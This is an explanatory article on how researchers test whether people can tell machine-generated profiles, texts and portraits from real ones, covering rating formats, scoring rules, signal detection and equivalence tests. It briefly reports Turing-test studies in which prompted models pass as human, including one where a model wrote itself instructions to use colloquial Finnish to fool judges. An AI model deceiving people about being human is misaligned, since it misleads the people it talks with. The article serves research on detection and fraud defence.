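# Can people tell machine-generated profiles from real ones? Human discrimination tests for synthetic text and images

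## What is a human discrimination test, and why apply one to profiles?

A human discrimination test is an experiment in which people judge whether items are real or machine-generated. Only the experimenter knows where each item came from, so the answers of the participants, or raters, show how well people can tell real items from generated ones by looking or reading alone. An item can be a photograph, a paragraph or a whole online profile, the page where someone presents themselves on a professional network, a dating service or a social media site. A generated profile describes no real person, and its text, portrait or both came from a machine.

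In the simplest trial, a rater sees one headshot or reads one short biography and judges whether it is real or generated. A rater who guesses will be right about half the time, so researchers compare the result with a chance level of 50%. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer version on a web page they built to imitate a social media platform. The study was completed by 104 people, nearly all aged 18 to 30. Each participant browsed one invented user's profile and posts, then rated on a five-point scale how consistent the identity was, how plausible the lifestyle was, how well captions fitted pictures and how coherent the posts were over time. Participants then judged ten photographs as definitely real, probably real, probably AI-generated or definitely AI-generated. They were told not to search online, and their small payment did not depend on correct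 answers. When "probably" and "definitely" answers are counted alike, participants were right 61.4% of the time.

### What a profile contains and what can generate it

A LinkedIn profile has a name, a portrait, a biography, a job history and an education history. Mink, Luo and colleagues (2022) filled in all of these fields in *DeepPhish* to study how people react to fake profiles. Social media profiles also have posts with captions, tags and pictures.

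Some parts of a profile are simple to generate. A job history, for example, is a list that a program can fill by sampling entries from real résumés, as Mink and colleagues did. In *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles*, Paradise, Cohen and colleagues (2018) picked each job according to how often it follows the previous one in a database of some 20,000 real people. Biographies and portraits have no such fixed structure, so researchers and fraudsters use language models and image generators for them.

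A language model learns from a very large body of writing which words are likely to come next, and it writes text by adding one word or word fragment at a time. Mink and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it further on 1,200 résumés for each of three professions. Its biographies were still inconsistent: one billing manager works "part-time" at a company and then "full-time part-time". Recent models can keep the details of an invented person's life consistent. Peng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro make up people with 28 attributes each and write ten posts to match. One of them is a legal specialist in Hong Kong who earns 18,000 Hong Kong dollars a month, reads on the commute and keeps a hamster.

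For several years, the most convincing fake portraits came from Nvidia's StyleGAN, a family of generative adversarial networks (GANs). Training a GAN sets two neural networks against each other. One generates faces from random numbers, and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs. Both improve as they train, so the process resembles a discrimination test repeated many times with a machine as the rater. StyleGAN doesn't take written instructions, so users generate faces until they get one they want to keep. Its typical flaws are distorted accessories, warped backgrounds and odd asymmetries.

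A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. Chat-based image models are more convenient because the user can ask an assistant for a picture, and then for changes, in ordinary sentences. Both kinds of model can produce a picture of a person in a particular job, room or light, and can put the same invented person in several scenes, as a feed of posts requires. Peng and colleagues prepared an album of reference pictures for each invented user to keep appearance, home and belongings the same across posts.

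### From the imitation game to single faces and texts

The idea of testing a machine by a human judge's mistakes goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaces the question of whether machines can think with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman without knowing which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives a numerical forecast of how well machines would do.

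Like Turing's test, tests on profiles hide whether the material is real or machine-generated, but they leave out the conversation. Turing's interrogator could ask about anything and follow up on an evasive reply, whereas a rater judging a portrait or a biography sees only the finished item. This makes the generator's task easier, because it has to produce only one good item and never has to respond. However, a suspicious rater can re-examine the item as often as the experimenter allows.

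Over the past few years, researchers have run such tests on single items of nearly every kind. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, list studies on faces, poems, pictures and written self-presentations, along with a survey of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing about images, audio and text. They also analyse one of the largest tests, which a blogger posted online in 2024. It showed 11,123 people 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and the median participant got 60% right. The participants were blog readers who chose to take the test, so the general public may do worse.

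Tests on posts follow the same pattern. In *When Detection Fails*, a 2025 study of generated tweets, participants saw tweets in groups of six, three human-written and three generated, and labelled each one. The researchers added two items obviously written by a chat assistant, one beginning "As an AI assistant", to catch participants who weren't reading.

### Two opposite reasons for running a test

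Some researchers run these tests to measure the danger of fraud. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 covered AI-related scams separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These scams use fake social profiles, cloned voices and forged documents, and the total does not show how much was lost to fake profiles alone. Romance and confidence fraud and employment fraud also often begin with a profile. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, puts their 2025 losses at $929 million and $362.9 million respectively, with or without AI.

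Employers face false applicants. One advertisement for a remote job drew AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam, according to The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026). In October 2026, South Korean police were investigating a suspected North Korean IT worker whom a private company had hired under a false identity (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*). It was the first such case that South Korean authorities had disclosed. North Korean applicants who use stolen identities, forged documents and AI tools have also moved beyond technology jobs into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*.

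Scammers can make fake profiles without a generator. TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026) describes some who still create batches of recruiter profiles with copied photographs. But a reverse image search can find a copied photograph, and software can spot a biography that repeats a template. Mink and colleagues point out that generated portraits and texts escape both checks because each one is new. Detection then depends more on the judgment of the person looking at the profile, which a discrimination test measures.

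Other researchers run the same kind of test to show that invented data are realistic. Privacy researchers need profiles with known private facts attached, but privacy law, consent rules and data-governance constraints make real ones hard to collect and share (*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, 2026), so they generate them. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), Yukhymenko and colleagues used GPT-4 to create 300 invented people and had them comment in simulated Reddit-style threads. Forty participants then judged single comments, 500 generated and 500 from Reddit, and were right 51.9% of the time. Paradise and colleagues wanted decoy profiles that would attract attackers on professional networks, and ideally even recruiters would be unable to pick out the decoys. In *SimSpark* (2025), a system that simulates social media users, participants' difficulty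 in telling simulated users from real ones likewise counts in the system's favour.

The finding that people cannot tell generated profiles from real ones is therefore a warning in a study of fraud and evidence of quality in a study of synthetic data. The two kinds of study also prepare their test items differently. Mink and colleagues chose 30 StyleGAN2 portraits with noticeable flaws, to represent a bad case for the attacker, and used biographies with visible errors. If people accept such profiles, that suggests better ones would do at least as well. Researchers who build datasets and decoys clean up their items before testing them. Paradise and colleagues discarded the artificial profiles whose career sequences looked least like the real ones. Yukhymenko and colleagues reviewed every comment by hand and repaired 23 that contained gibberish or stray code. Seven annotators checked all of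 Peng and colleagues' images and asked for corrections to implausible scenes and malformed lettering. Cleaning is legitimate when researchers will release the cleaned set, but the score then measures the generator and its editors together. That score may still be informative about fraud, since a patient scammer can edit too, but it is a poor guide to how thousands of unchecked profiles would do.

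The purpose of a test also affects which number readers see. For photographs, the main text of Peng and colleagues' paper reports a "weighted accuracy" of 0.44, which is better than chance even though it is below 0.5. The measure gives one point for a correct "definitely", half a point for a correct "probably" and nothing for a wrong answer, so a rater who picked among the four answers at random would average 0.375. The plain accuracy of 61.4% is also above chance, but it appears only in the appendix. Participants had some ability to tell real photographs from generated ones, though the photographs were hard to judge.

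Yukhymenko and colleagues' raters had an accuracy of 51.9%, which is close to guessing. They labelled most comments human-written, including 83% of the real ones and 79% of the generated ones. The comments were also short, with a median length of 69 characters across the dataset, so raters had little to go on. The result supports the claim that a single generated comment passes as human-written, but the study did not test whether readers would believe an invented person was real after reading all of the roughly 26 comments attributed to them.

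Synthetic data is sometimes certified without asking people to judge its origin. For *Privasis* (2026), a large collection of invented private records, seven annotators judged whether each text was natural and coherent without knowing its source. They approved 113 of 128 generated records and 111 of 128 human-written ones. This is good evidence that the generated records read well, but it doesn't show whether the annotators could have told them from the human-written ones.

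### Telling, noticing and trusting

A discrimination test measures whether people can tell fakes from real items when they know that some items are fake and are trying to find them. This gets confused with whether people notice a fake when nobody has asked them to look, and with whether they trust what they see, regardless of where they think it came from. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) explains that realistic fakes go unnoticed on social media because people typically look at an image for a fraction of a second and often suspect nothing.

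Mink and colleagues' experiment shows how the three can differ. Its 286 participants played a project manager who receives connection requests from supposed new colleagues after a company merger. Each participant saw three profiles. One combined a real photograph with text assembled from real résumés, and the other two contained generated material with some flaw. Participants rated how trustworthy each profile seemed, gave their reasons, and accepted or ignored the request. Some were told nothing about fake profiles, some were told that a few might be AI-generated, and the rest got the same warning and a tutorial on typical flaws. Participants did not have to sort the profiles into real and generated, so the study has no accuracy score.

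Without a warning, participants accepted 79% to 85% of requests from the flawed profiles, compared with 90% from the consistent one. Warnings and tutorials lowered acceptance, especially for profiles with a malformed photograph, a garbled biography or a biography that contradicted the job history, but acceptance never fell below 43% in any condition.

Participants seldom mentioned the flaws in their written reasons. Across all three groups, 21% of responses to profiles with a malformed photograph mentioned the problem, compared with 19% for biographies that contradicted the career and 13% for garbled biographies. Only one participant commented that a face looked too young for the job history. These may be undercounts, since participants wrote down what had swayed their rating and could have left out other things they noticed.

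Participants who noticed a flaw did not necessarily become suspicious either. One unwarned participant thought a profile "looks excellent" and only wondered what was going on with the photograph. Many who spotted repetitive or incoherent writing, including some who had been warned, attributed it to the owner's poor communication skills. Participants could more easily attribute a strange photograph to a machine once they knew that machines might be involved.

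In a 2023 article for The Conversation, researchers who had tested GAN faces reported that people were more likely to trust information from a face they had earlier judged to be real, even when it was generated. Trust also fell once participants learned that artificial faces might be present. Mink and colleagues looked for the same effect on honest profiles. The average rating of the consistent profile fell only slightly, from 76.8 out of 100 without a warning to 72.1 after the tutorial, and chance could explain the difference. People can also accept a request without much trust. The merger gave participants a reason to be polite to strangers, and some felt a social pressure to connect that had little to do with whether the face was real.

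## How are raters asked to judge whether a profile is real?

Researchers can use at least six formats to ask raters whether an item is real. Two formats can give different scores for the same raters and items, because each leaves out some information that another records.

### Single items and pairs

The simplest format shows raters one item at a time, as people usually see profiles, and asks a yes/no question such as *Did a real person write this biography?* The format records two kinds of mistake, accepting a generated item and rejecting a real one, but not how sure the rater was. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, each rater judged 50 comments this way, so guesses counted the same as confident answers.

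Some researchers add a third answer to reduce guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic images as legal evidence, gave each participant ten authentic and ten synthetic images and an "Unsure" option. Participants chose it in 146 of 2,720 responses (5.4%), which the researchers reported separately and left out of the accuracy figure. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) treats its "Not sure" answers the same way. Accuracy then covers only the judgments that raters felt able to make, and the hardest items are probably excluded most often.

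In a two-alternative forced choice, raters see a real and a generated item together and answer a question such as "Which of these two portraits shows a real person, the left or the right?" *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021) used this format in all four of its experiments. Raters who find every face convincing still have to pick one, so a tendency to answer "real" cannot distort the score. Shuffling the sides keeps a preference for the left from distorting it.

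A forced choice can't show how often people would accept the generated portrait on its own. A rater may find both portraits suspicious and pick the less suspicious one, and the choice can depend on a slight difference in lighting that nobody would notice in a single picture. Pairs are also easier to judge. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, an unbiased rater who gets 69% right with single items would get 76% right with pairs, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

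Raters who see no difference between two items have to guess unless the question lets them call a tie: *Which portrait looks more real, the left or the right, or are they equally realistic?* The human study behind *TRIG* (2026), a measure of how realistic the texture of generated images looks, allowed ties. Ties help researchers distinguish raters who saw no difference from raters who disagreed, since a forced choice gives an even split in both cases. But some people call a tie much more readily than others, and researchers have to decide how to score ties. *TRIG* also included pairs of two real items. If raters keep preferring one real item to another, their choices depend on something other than whether an item is real.

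### Scales

With an ordinal scale, raters choose from several ordered answers, for example whether a photograph is definitely real, probably real, probably AI-generated or definitely AI-generated. Each answer records both a judgment and a level of confidence, so researchers can check whether people are right more often when they feel sure.

Raters' scores depend heavily on the rule used to score their answers. From the same answers, Peng and colleagues computed a plain accuracy of 61.4%, a weighted accuracy of 0.44, and a "strict" accuracy of 26.7%, which gives credit only for a correct "definitely". A rater who was always right but always said "probably" would score 100%, 50% and 0% on the three measures.

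A rating scale with an even number of options forces raters to take a side, while an odd number lets them avoid it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) used five options. Each of the 214 participants read four posts, one as a person had written it and three that a language model had reworked, and rated how far they agreed that each was "written entirely by a human, without the use of AI". They chose the middle option, "Don't know / can't say", 13.2% of the time. Accuracy was 49.1%, which looks like guessing, but that figure counts every "don't know" as an error. Without those answers, accuracy was 56.5%.

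Researchers can also ask raters to score a profile's quality without mentioning its origin. In Peng and colleagues' ratings of whole accounts, average scores ranged from 3.48 out of 5 for lifestyle plausibility to 3.94 for consistent identity. Every account was synthetic, so there are no scores for real accounts to compare with these respectable results.

On a sliding scale, raters place a text anywhere between 0 (certainly machine) and 100 (certainly human) instead of choosing from fixed steps. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts this way. A slider can help compare generators because it picks up small shifts that a yes/no answer would hide. The average rating for each of the six language models fell between 44 and 55. However, an average near 50 can come from raters who are all unsure or from two groups who are certain of opposite answers.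 Researchers also have to choose a cut-off before they can calculate accuracy, and people differ in how much of the scale they use.

### Revealing text in steps

All of these formats show the whole item at once. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, instead revealed each passage gradually and asked raters at every step whether a person or a machine wrote it. Half of the passages came from the web and half from GPT-2. Raters first saw 16 tokens (words or word fragments) and chose between "definitely" or "possibly" human-written and "definitely" or "possibly" machine-generated. The excerpt then doubled in length, with the new text in bold, and they answered again, continuing until they had read all 192 tokens.

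After 16 tokens, "possibly human" was by far the most common answer. As raters saw more text, they became more confident and many changed their minds, and by the end they chose "human" and "machine" about equally often. Early mistakes were mostly generated passages that raters took for human writing, but later they also mistook human writing for generated text. Raters needed much less text to settle on "human" than on "machine". They seem to have assumed that a person was writing until they found a reason to think otherwise.

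This matters for tests that use very short items, such as Yukhymenko and colleagues' comments, which were typically about as long as Ippolito and colleagues' first step. Raters in that test leaned towards "human", which may reflect a starting assumption more than a judgement of the text.

When a rater guesses repeatedly as more of a passage is revealed, the guesses are not independent. A rater who has already answered "human" twice may be slow to change the answer, and one who knows that more text is coming can put off deciding. Showing each of five groups a single length would avoid both problems but require five times as many raters. The result also depends on who the raters are. Ippolito and colleagues first used crowd workers, whose accuracy stayed around 50% even on the full passages. University students who had first gone through ten examples with the researchers judged 71.4% of the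 full passages correctly.

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) turned the stepwise format into a game. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time, knowing that a person had written the first, and stopped when they thought a machine had taken over. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. In rounds with at least one generated sentence, they chose a generated sentence 72.3% of the time. Players can therefore detect a change some sentences after it happens, which a yes/no question about the whole passage would miss. The format suits profiles whose owner wrote the opening and left the rest to an assistant, but it is little help in testing whether people can recognize text that a machine wrote from the first word.

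### What raters know, see and earn

Raters answer differently depending on how many fakes they expect. For *HYPE*, a benchmark for image generators, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) told raters that exactly half of the images were fake, because crowd workers discuss tasks on forums and some would have learned the ratio anyway and approached the task differently from the others. Yukhymenko and colleagues told raters only that "one part" of the comments came from language models.

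Loth and colleagues did not tell participants that about 98% of their texts were machine-made. A rater who expects a balanced mix of human and machine texts will spread their answers around the middle whatever the texts are like. If the 2,318 judgments were spread evenly over the texts, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is weak evidence for the finding that people could not tell human from machine writing.

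In Joos and colleagues' study, three of every four posts were altered, so a participant who always answered "human" would have been right only a quarter of the time. Participants first rated how trustworthy the posts were, with no mention of AI, and then judged authorship. This order keeps suspicion of AI from affecting the trust ratings, but it means participants had already read the posts once when they judged authorship.

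Time limits change what a test measures. One version of *HYPE* shows each image for half a second at first, then shortens the exposure when the rater does well and lengthens it after mistakes, within a range of 100 milliseconds to one second. Scrambled images follow each picture to prevent afterimages. This version measures the shortest exposure a person needs to tell real images from generated ones, which is closer to scrolling past a portrait than to vetting a job applicant. The other version sets no time limit and counts errors on 50 real and 50 generated images. Both versions ranked the face generators in the same order, but the timed one took each rater an hour instead of ten minutes and cost about $360 per generator instead of $60.

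Raters who are told the right answer after each item can adjust, so their scores combine the ability they started with and what they learned during the test. They may not learn much. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to judge self-descriptions of the kind found in online profiles. Participants who got immediate feedback on descriptions from professional profiles were right 51.2% of the time.

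Paying raters for correct answers is meant to rule out lack of effort as an explanation for low accuracy. In Jakesch and colleagues' dating experiment, raters were rewarded for correct answers, and accuracy was still only 51.6%. Yukhymenko and colleagues paid a flat $10 for a task of 25 to 30 minutes, so raters who answered at random earned as much as careful ones.

Rewards can also backfire. Dugan and colleagues' game gave five points for picking the exact sentence where the generated text began, fewer for a late guess and none for an early one. Some players collected points without reading by always picking the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out their answers. In the same study, students whose course credit depended on their score improved over time, while students who got credit for taking part did not. But the first group also received a detailed guide to spotting generated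 text, so it's unclear whether the incentive or the guide helped.

Screening also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues admitted only raters who had correctly sorted at least 65% of both the real and the fake images in a trial set, so their scores describe people who were already fairly good at the task. Ippolito and colleagues hid instructions such as "please select definitely" in a tenth of their questions. Crowd workers followed them 83% of the time and students 91.8%, which suggests that some of the crowd workers' poor results came from careless reading.

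Long sessions tire raters. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake" by default.

### The wording of the answers

Yukhymenko and colleagues asked raters, "Was the text written by a real human being?", but the "yes" option described a post that "appears as authentic and readable as typical posts" on large platforms. The "no" option mentioned "odd wording or synthetic text patterns". Raters therefore had to judge how well a comment read as well as who wrote it, since a fluent generated comment could fit "yes" and an oddly worded human one could fit "no". The information sheet also included the claim that realistic synthetic texts "could significantly benefit researchers", which may have nudged some raters towards "yes". The wording could help explain why raters called so many comments human,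 but the size of any effect is unknown because no second group saw neutral options.

Asking raters about the writing instead of its source can work better. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether self-descriptions were nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, then labelled a description as generated if at least one in three readers had called it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. Some of the gain may come from pooling two or three readers per text, but the result still shows that people noticed useful signs and didn't rely on them when asked directly about the source.

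The word "real" is ambiguous for profiles. A real person may have asked a chat assistant to polish their biography, and a scammer may have written a fake one by hand. Joos and colleagues ask about writing done entirely without AI, so the polished biography would count as machine-made even though its owner exists. News raises a similar problem, since a machine-written report of a true event isn't fake news, so Loth and colleagues use two sliders, one for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. A profile test could likewise ask separately whether the person exists and whether a machine wrote the text.

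### Choosing the items

Researchers can test a generator's typical output or only its best. Zhou and colleagues drew images at random from 5,000 outputs of each generator, and Joos and colleagues always used the first version the model generated. Both methods estimate how convincing typical output is, but they underestimate how convincing a profile could be if a scammer chose and edited it carefully.

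The real items need as much care as the synthetic ones, because any systematic difference between the two sets gives raters a clue unrelated to how well the machine imitates people. Ippolito and colleagues took their human passages from web text similar to GPT-2's training data and compared passages of equal length. Even so, stripping out the web formatting left odd fragments in some human passages, and raters often mistook these for machine errors.

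Joos and colleagues matched topics by having the models rewrite real posts, and no participant saw both versions of a post. But the rewritten posts had on average 42% more words and 92% more paragraphs. Participants could therefore have recognized them by length and layout, although only 26% said they relied on length when rating trust.

Real and generated portraits have to match in crop and resolution. Zhou and colleagues aligned and cropped one set of celebrity photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, a size at which many flaws disappear. They point out that low resolution makes some collections of real photographs look less realistic, so generated images can more easily seem more real than the photographs.

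The real items should also be absent from the generator's training data. Zhou and colleagues took their real photographs from the training set itself. If a generator has memorised a photograph and reproduces it closely, raters are judging a copy of a real picture, and their failure to spot it shows nothing about invented faces. With text, this requirement conflicts with the need for real items written without machine help. Joos and colleagues used LinkedIn posts from before 2020 to rule out the use of chat assistants, but public posts of that age are also likely to be in the training data of later language models. Recent posts avoid that problem, but some will be partly machine-written.

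### A checklist for reading a methods section

The details that decide what a score means are often in an appendix. These questions cover most of them.

- What exact question did raters read, and does it ask about origin, realism or trust?
- Do the answer options describe anything besides origin, such as how readable a text is?
- What share of the items was generated, and did raters know it?
- What did the researchers do with "don't know" answers and ties? If they left them out, how many were there?
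- Did raters have a time limit, feedback or a reward for being right?
- How many items did each rater judge, and did anyone check that they were paying attention?
- How many different items were there? Joos and colleagues' 856 judgments all go back to six original posts, so a quirk in one post could sway the result.
- Who chose or repaired the generated items before the test, and by what rule?
- Where do the real items come from, and do they match the generated ones in topic, length, date, crop and resolution?
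- Could the generator have seen the real items during training?
- Which model made the items, and when?

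## When does a score count as failure to tell the difference?

Researchers use several rules to decide that people cannot tell real items from generated ones. The same set of answers can meet one rule and break another. Common rules are:

- Accuracy is close to 50%.
- Accuracy does not differ significantly from 50%.
- The confidence interval around the accuracy includes 50%.
- An equivalence test shows that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.
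- Raters call generated items real as often as they call real items real.
- Raters are right no more than 70% of the time, the figure in a forecast that Turing made in 1950.

Researchers have not agreed on what "close to 50%" means. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of studies on recognising generated content, lists one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. The review describes this result, about 60% overall if half the texts are generated, as only slightly better than chance. Other researchers use similar words for 52%.

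### What a non-significant result leaves open

A significance test assumes that raters are guessing. The p-value is the probability that guessers would score at least as far from 50% as the raters did. By convention, researchers reject the assumption when p is below 0.05. A larger p means only that they cannot rule out guessing, because people with a slight ability to tell the difference could easily get the same score.

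A non-significant result is weak evidence that raters can't tell the difference if the test collected few judgments. Suppose raters' true accuracy is 60% and a test collects 50 judgments. A significant result then requires at least 33 correct answers, which happens in only about one test in four. In the other three, researchers would conclude that raters did "no better than chance". Researchers need about 200 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, about 800 for 55%, and about 4,900 for 52%. If a non-significant result counts as failure to tell the difference, a generator is more likely to pass when the study is small.

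Some published conclusions rest on very few people. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes studies in which eight spine surgeons and trainees could not distinguish AI-written personal statements from human ones, and seven university instructors struggled with machine-written student questions. Each person may have read many texts, but seven or eight people are a weak basis for a claim about a profession.

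A confidence interval is useful because its width shows how precisely a test measured accuracy. If raters get 26 of 50 judgments right, their accuracy is 52% and the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 66%. That range includes both 50%, the score expected from guessing, and 65%. Checking only whether the interval includes 50% gives nearly the same result as the significance test, so it is not a stricter rule.

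In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) registered in advance that ChatGPT 5.2 would pass their test if the result was not statistically significant, and they expected it to fail. The test was small, with 36 participants in Finland. Each typed questions to another person and to the model without knowing which was which, then tried to pick the human. In the final verdicts, 17 participants were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed (p = 0.865).

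The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all answers, so 0 is chance level. The average was 0.03, and its spread implies a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody had been undecided, that would mean an accuracy between 35% and 68%. Participants also gave a judgment after every question, and those answers narrow the range to roughly 40% to 57%, which is better evidence that they had little overall ability to tell the difference.

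A large study can also produce a misleading "no difference" result. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 115 people each judged 100 celebrity pictures, half of them made with ChatGPT. They were right 52% of the time (p = 0.084). A statistical model of the individual answers put accuracy at 51%, with an interval from 48% to 54%, so any average ability was small. But another 127 people, who saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, were right 58% of the time. The generated pictures did differ visibly from real ones, but most people needed something to compare them with.

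### Scores well below 50%

If people could not perceive any difference, their answers would be unrelated to where the items came from, and their accuracy would be close to 50%. Accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that raters do perceive a difference but misinterpret it, so reversing all their answers would give a score above chance.

In another of Kramer and colleagues' experiments, participants scored significantly below chance. The researchers took 96 photographs of ordinary people and had ChatGPT make a fictional face to match each one in background, lighting, sex and ethnicity. The 110 participants were right only 43% of the time (p < 0.001). They recognised an estimated 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the generated faces. Kramer and colleagues conclude that observers were unable to discriminate between the two kinds. It would be more exact to say that observers distinguished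 them to some extent, but called the generated faces real more often than the real ones. This pattern, called hyperrealism, also appears in other studies of portraits.

Raters may fail because they misread a visible difference or because there is no difference to see. The distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a portrait, since the fake succeeds either way. It matters more for defence, because training or software may be able to correct a misreading but could not help if there were nothing to see.

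Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, count below-chance scores as a pass. Their judges talked to a person and a machine and chose which was the person. When suitably prompted, three AI systems were chosen at least half the time, and in some cases judges did worse than chance. Their rule is sensible for measuring deception, but judges who pick the machine much more often than the person can tell the two apart, even though they misidentify which is human.

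An average near 50% can also hide systematic mistakes. Segersven and Henttonen sorted their participants' 178 judgments by the reasons given. Judgments based on style of language were wrong more often than right, with a score of −0.35. Those based on signs of a personal life scored 0.14, and those based on the known habits of language models scored 0.29. In 23 judgments, participants cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of these were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The model had written itself instructions to use colloquial Finnish, including everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

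### Separating ability from leaning

Accuracy depends on both how well raters distinguish real items from generated ones and how readily they answer "generated". In a test with equal numbers of each, a rater who always answers "real" scores 50%, even if they can tell the two apart. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of the ability to distinguish items and the tendency to answer "generated".

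The calculation needs the detection rate, which is the share of generated items that raters call generated, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items that they call generated. The model assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of how machine-made it looks. These impressions follow two bell curves of the same width, one for real items and one for generated items, each with its own average. The rater says "generated" when the impression passes a personal threshold.

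Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the curves. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means raters do not distinguish real items from synthetic ones, and a negative d′ means they judge synthetic items real more often than real ones. In Kramer and colleagues' test of fictional faces, d′ averaged −0.50. A positive c means raters lean towards answering "real".

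A rater who calls 69% of generated items and 31% of real ones generated has a d′ of 1, a c of 0 and an accuracy of 69%. A second rater is more reluctant to call items generated, and does so for 50% of generated items and 16% of real ones. This rater's d′ is also 1, but their c is 0.5 and their accuracy is 67%. At the same d′ and a c of 0.88, accuracy falls to 63%.

An unbiased rater puts the threshold halfway between the averages, d′/2 from each. Accuracy with single items is therefore Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With pairs, the rater compares two impressions whose difference averages d′. Because both impressions vary, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2). A d′ of 1 gives the 69% for single items and 76% for pairs mentioned earlier.

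Sensitivity is also easier to compare than percent correct between tests with different mixes of items. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, explains that people who lean towards labelling statements "true" look skilled when most of the statements are true. About 98% of Loth and colleagues' news texts are machine-made, so a rater who leans towards "human" will score badly even if they can tell the texts apart fairly well.

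The formulas don't give a usable score if a rater never calls a real item generated, because the false-alarm rate is then 0 and its z-value is minus infinity. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of real items. A rater with no false alarms on 25 real items then gets a rate of 1.9% instead of 0.

The second problem comes from pooling the answers of raters with different biases. If two raters each have a d′ of 1, but one strongly favours "real" (c = 1) and the other strongly favours "generated" (c = −1), their pooled answers give a d′ of only 0.62. Researchers avoid this by calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging, as Kramer and colleagues did.

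### Equivalence tests

A researcher who wants to show that people cannot tell has to reverse the starting assumption. An equivalence test begins by supposing that the difference is large enough to matter, and looks for evidence against that. The usual method is called two one-sided tests:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, before seeing the data.
2. Test whether the true difference is above the negative end of the margin.
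3. Test whether it is below the positive end.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests give p below 0.05. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

A small study produces a wide interval and fails, so researchers can no longer pass a generator simply by recruiting few raters.

*TextSeal* (2026) applies this method to a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. An ordinary test found no significant preference between watermarked and plain text (p = 0.54). That result doesn't establish that readers saw no difference, so the researchers added an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, counting ties between the two texts as evidence of no difference. *SCOOTER* (2025) uses the same method for images altered to mislead classification software. Altered images fail if people rate them either much less or much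 more real than genuine ones. Hyperrealistic portraits would fail for being rated too real.

Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, applied an equivalence test to d′ itself. Their system simulates beginners learning to program. In the test, 71 people watched replays of code being written and made 852 judgments about whether a student or a machine had written it. Accuracy was 52.8% with p = 0.053, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.11. Sensitivity was 0.15. With a margin of ±0.3, the larger of the two p-values was 0.038, so the simulated and real traces count as equivalent. The raters leaned towards "real", with a c of 0.24. (The paper gives −0.24 because it counts a recognised real trace as a hit.)

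Whether a score counts as failure to tell the difference depends on the equivalence margin. With a margin of ±0.25, the same data would not have shown equivalence. An unbiased rater with a d′ of 0.3 would be right 56% of the time, catching about 60 more of every thousand fakes than a guesser would and wrongly flagging about 60 fewer of every thousand real people. A company that screens many applicants might find that useful.

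A difference can also be detectable yet small enough to count as equivalence. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares ratings of two models for adjusting sound. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, which excludes zero but lies within the equivalence margin of 0.25. Similarly, *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzes 14 lie-detection experiments, with 32,776 judgments, and finds that people can be poor at spotting lies and still do substantially better than chance. A study should therefore test both whether people have any ability at all and whether it is large enough to matter.

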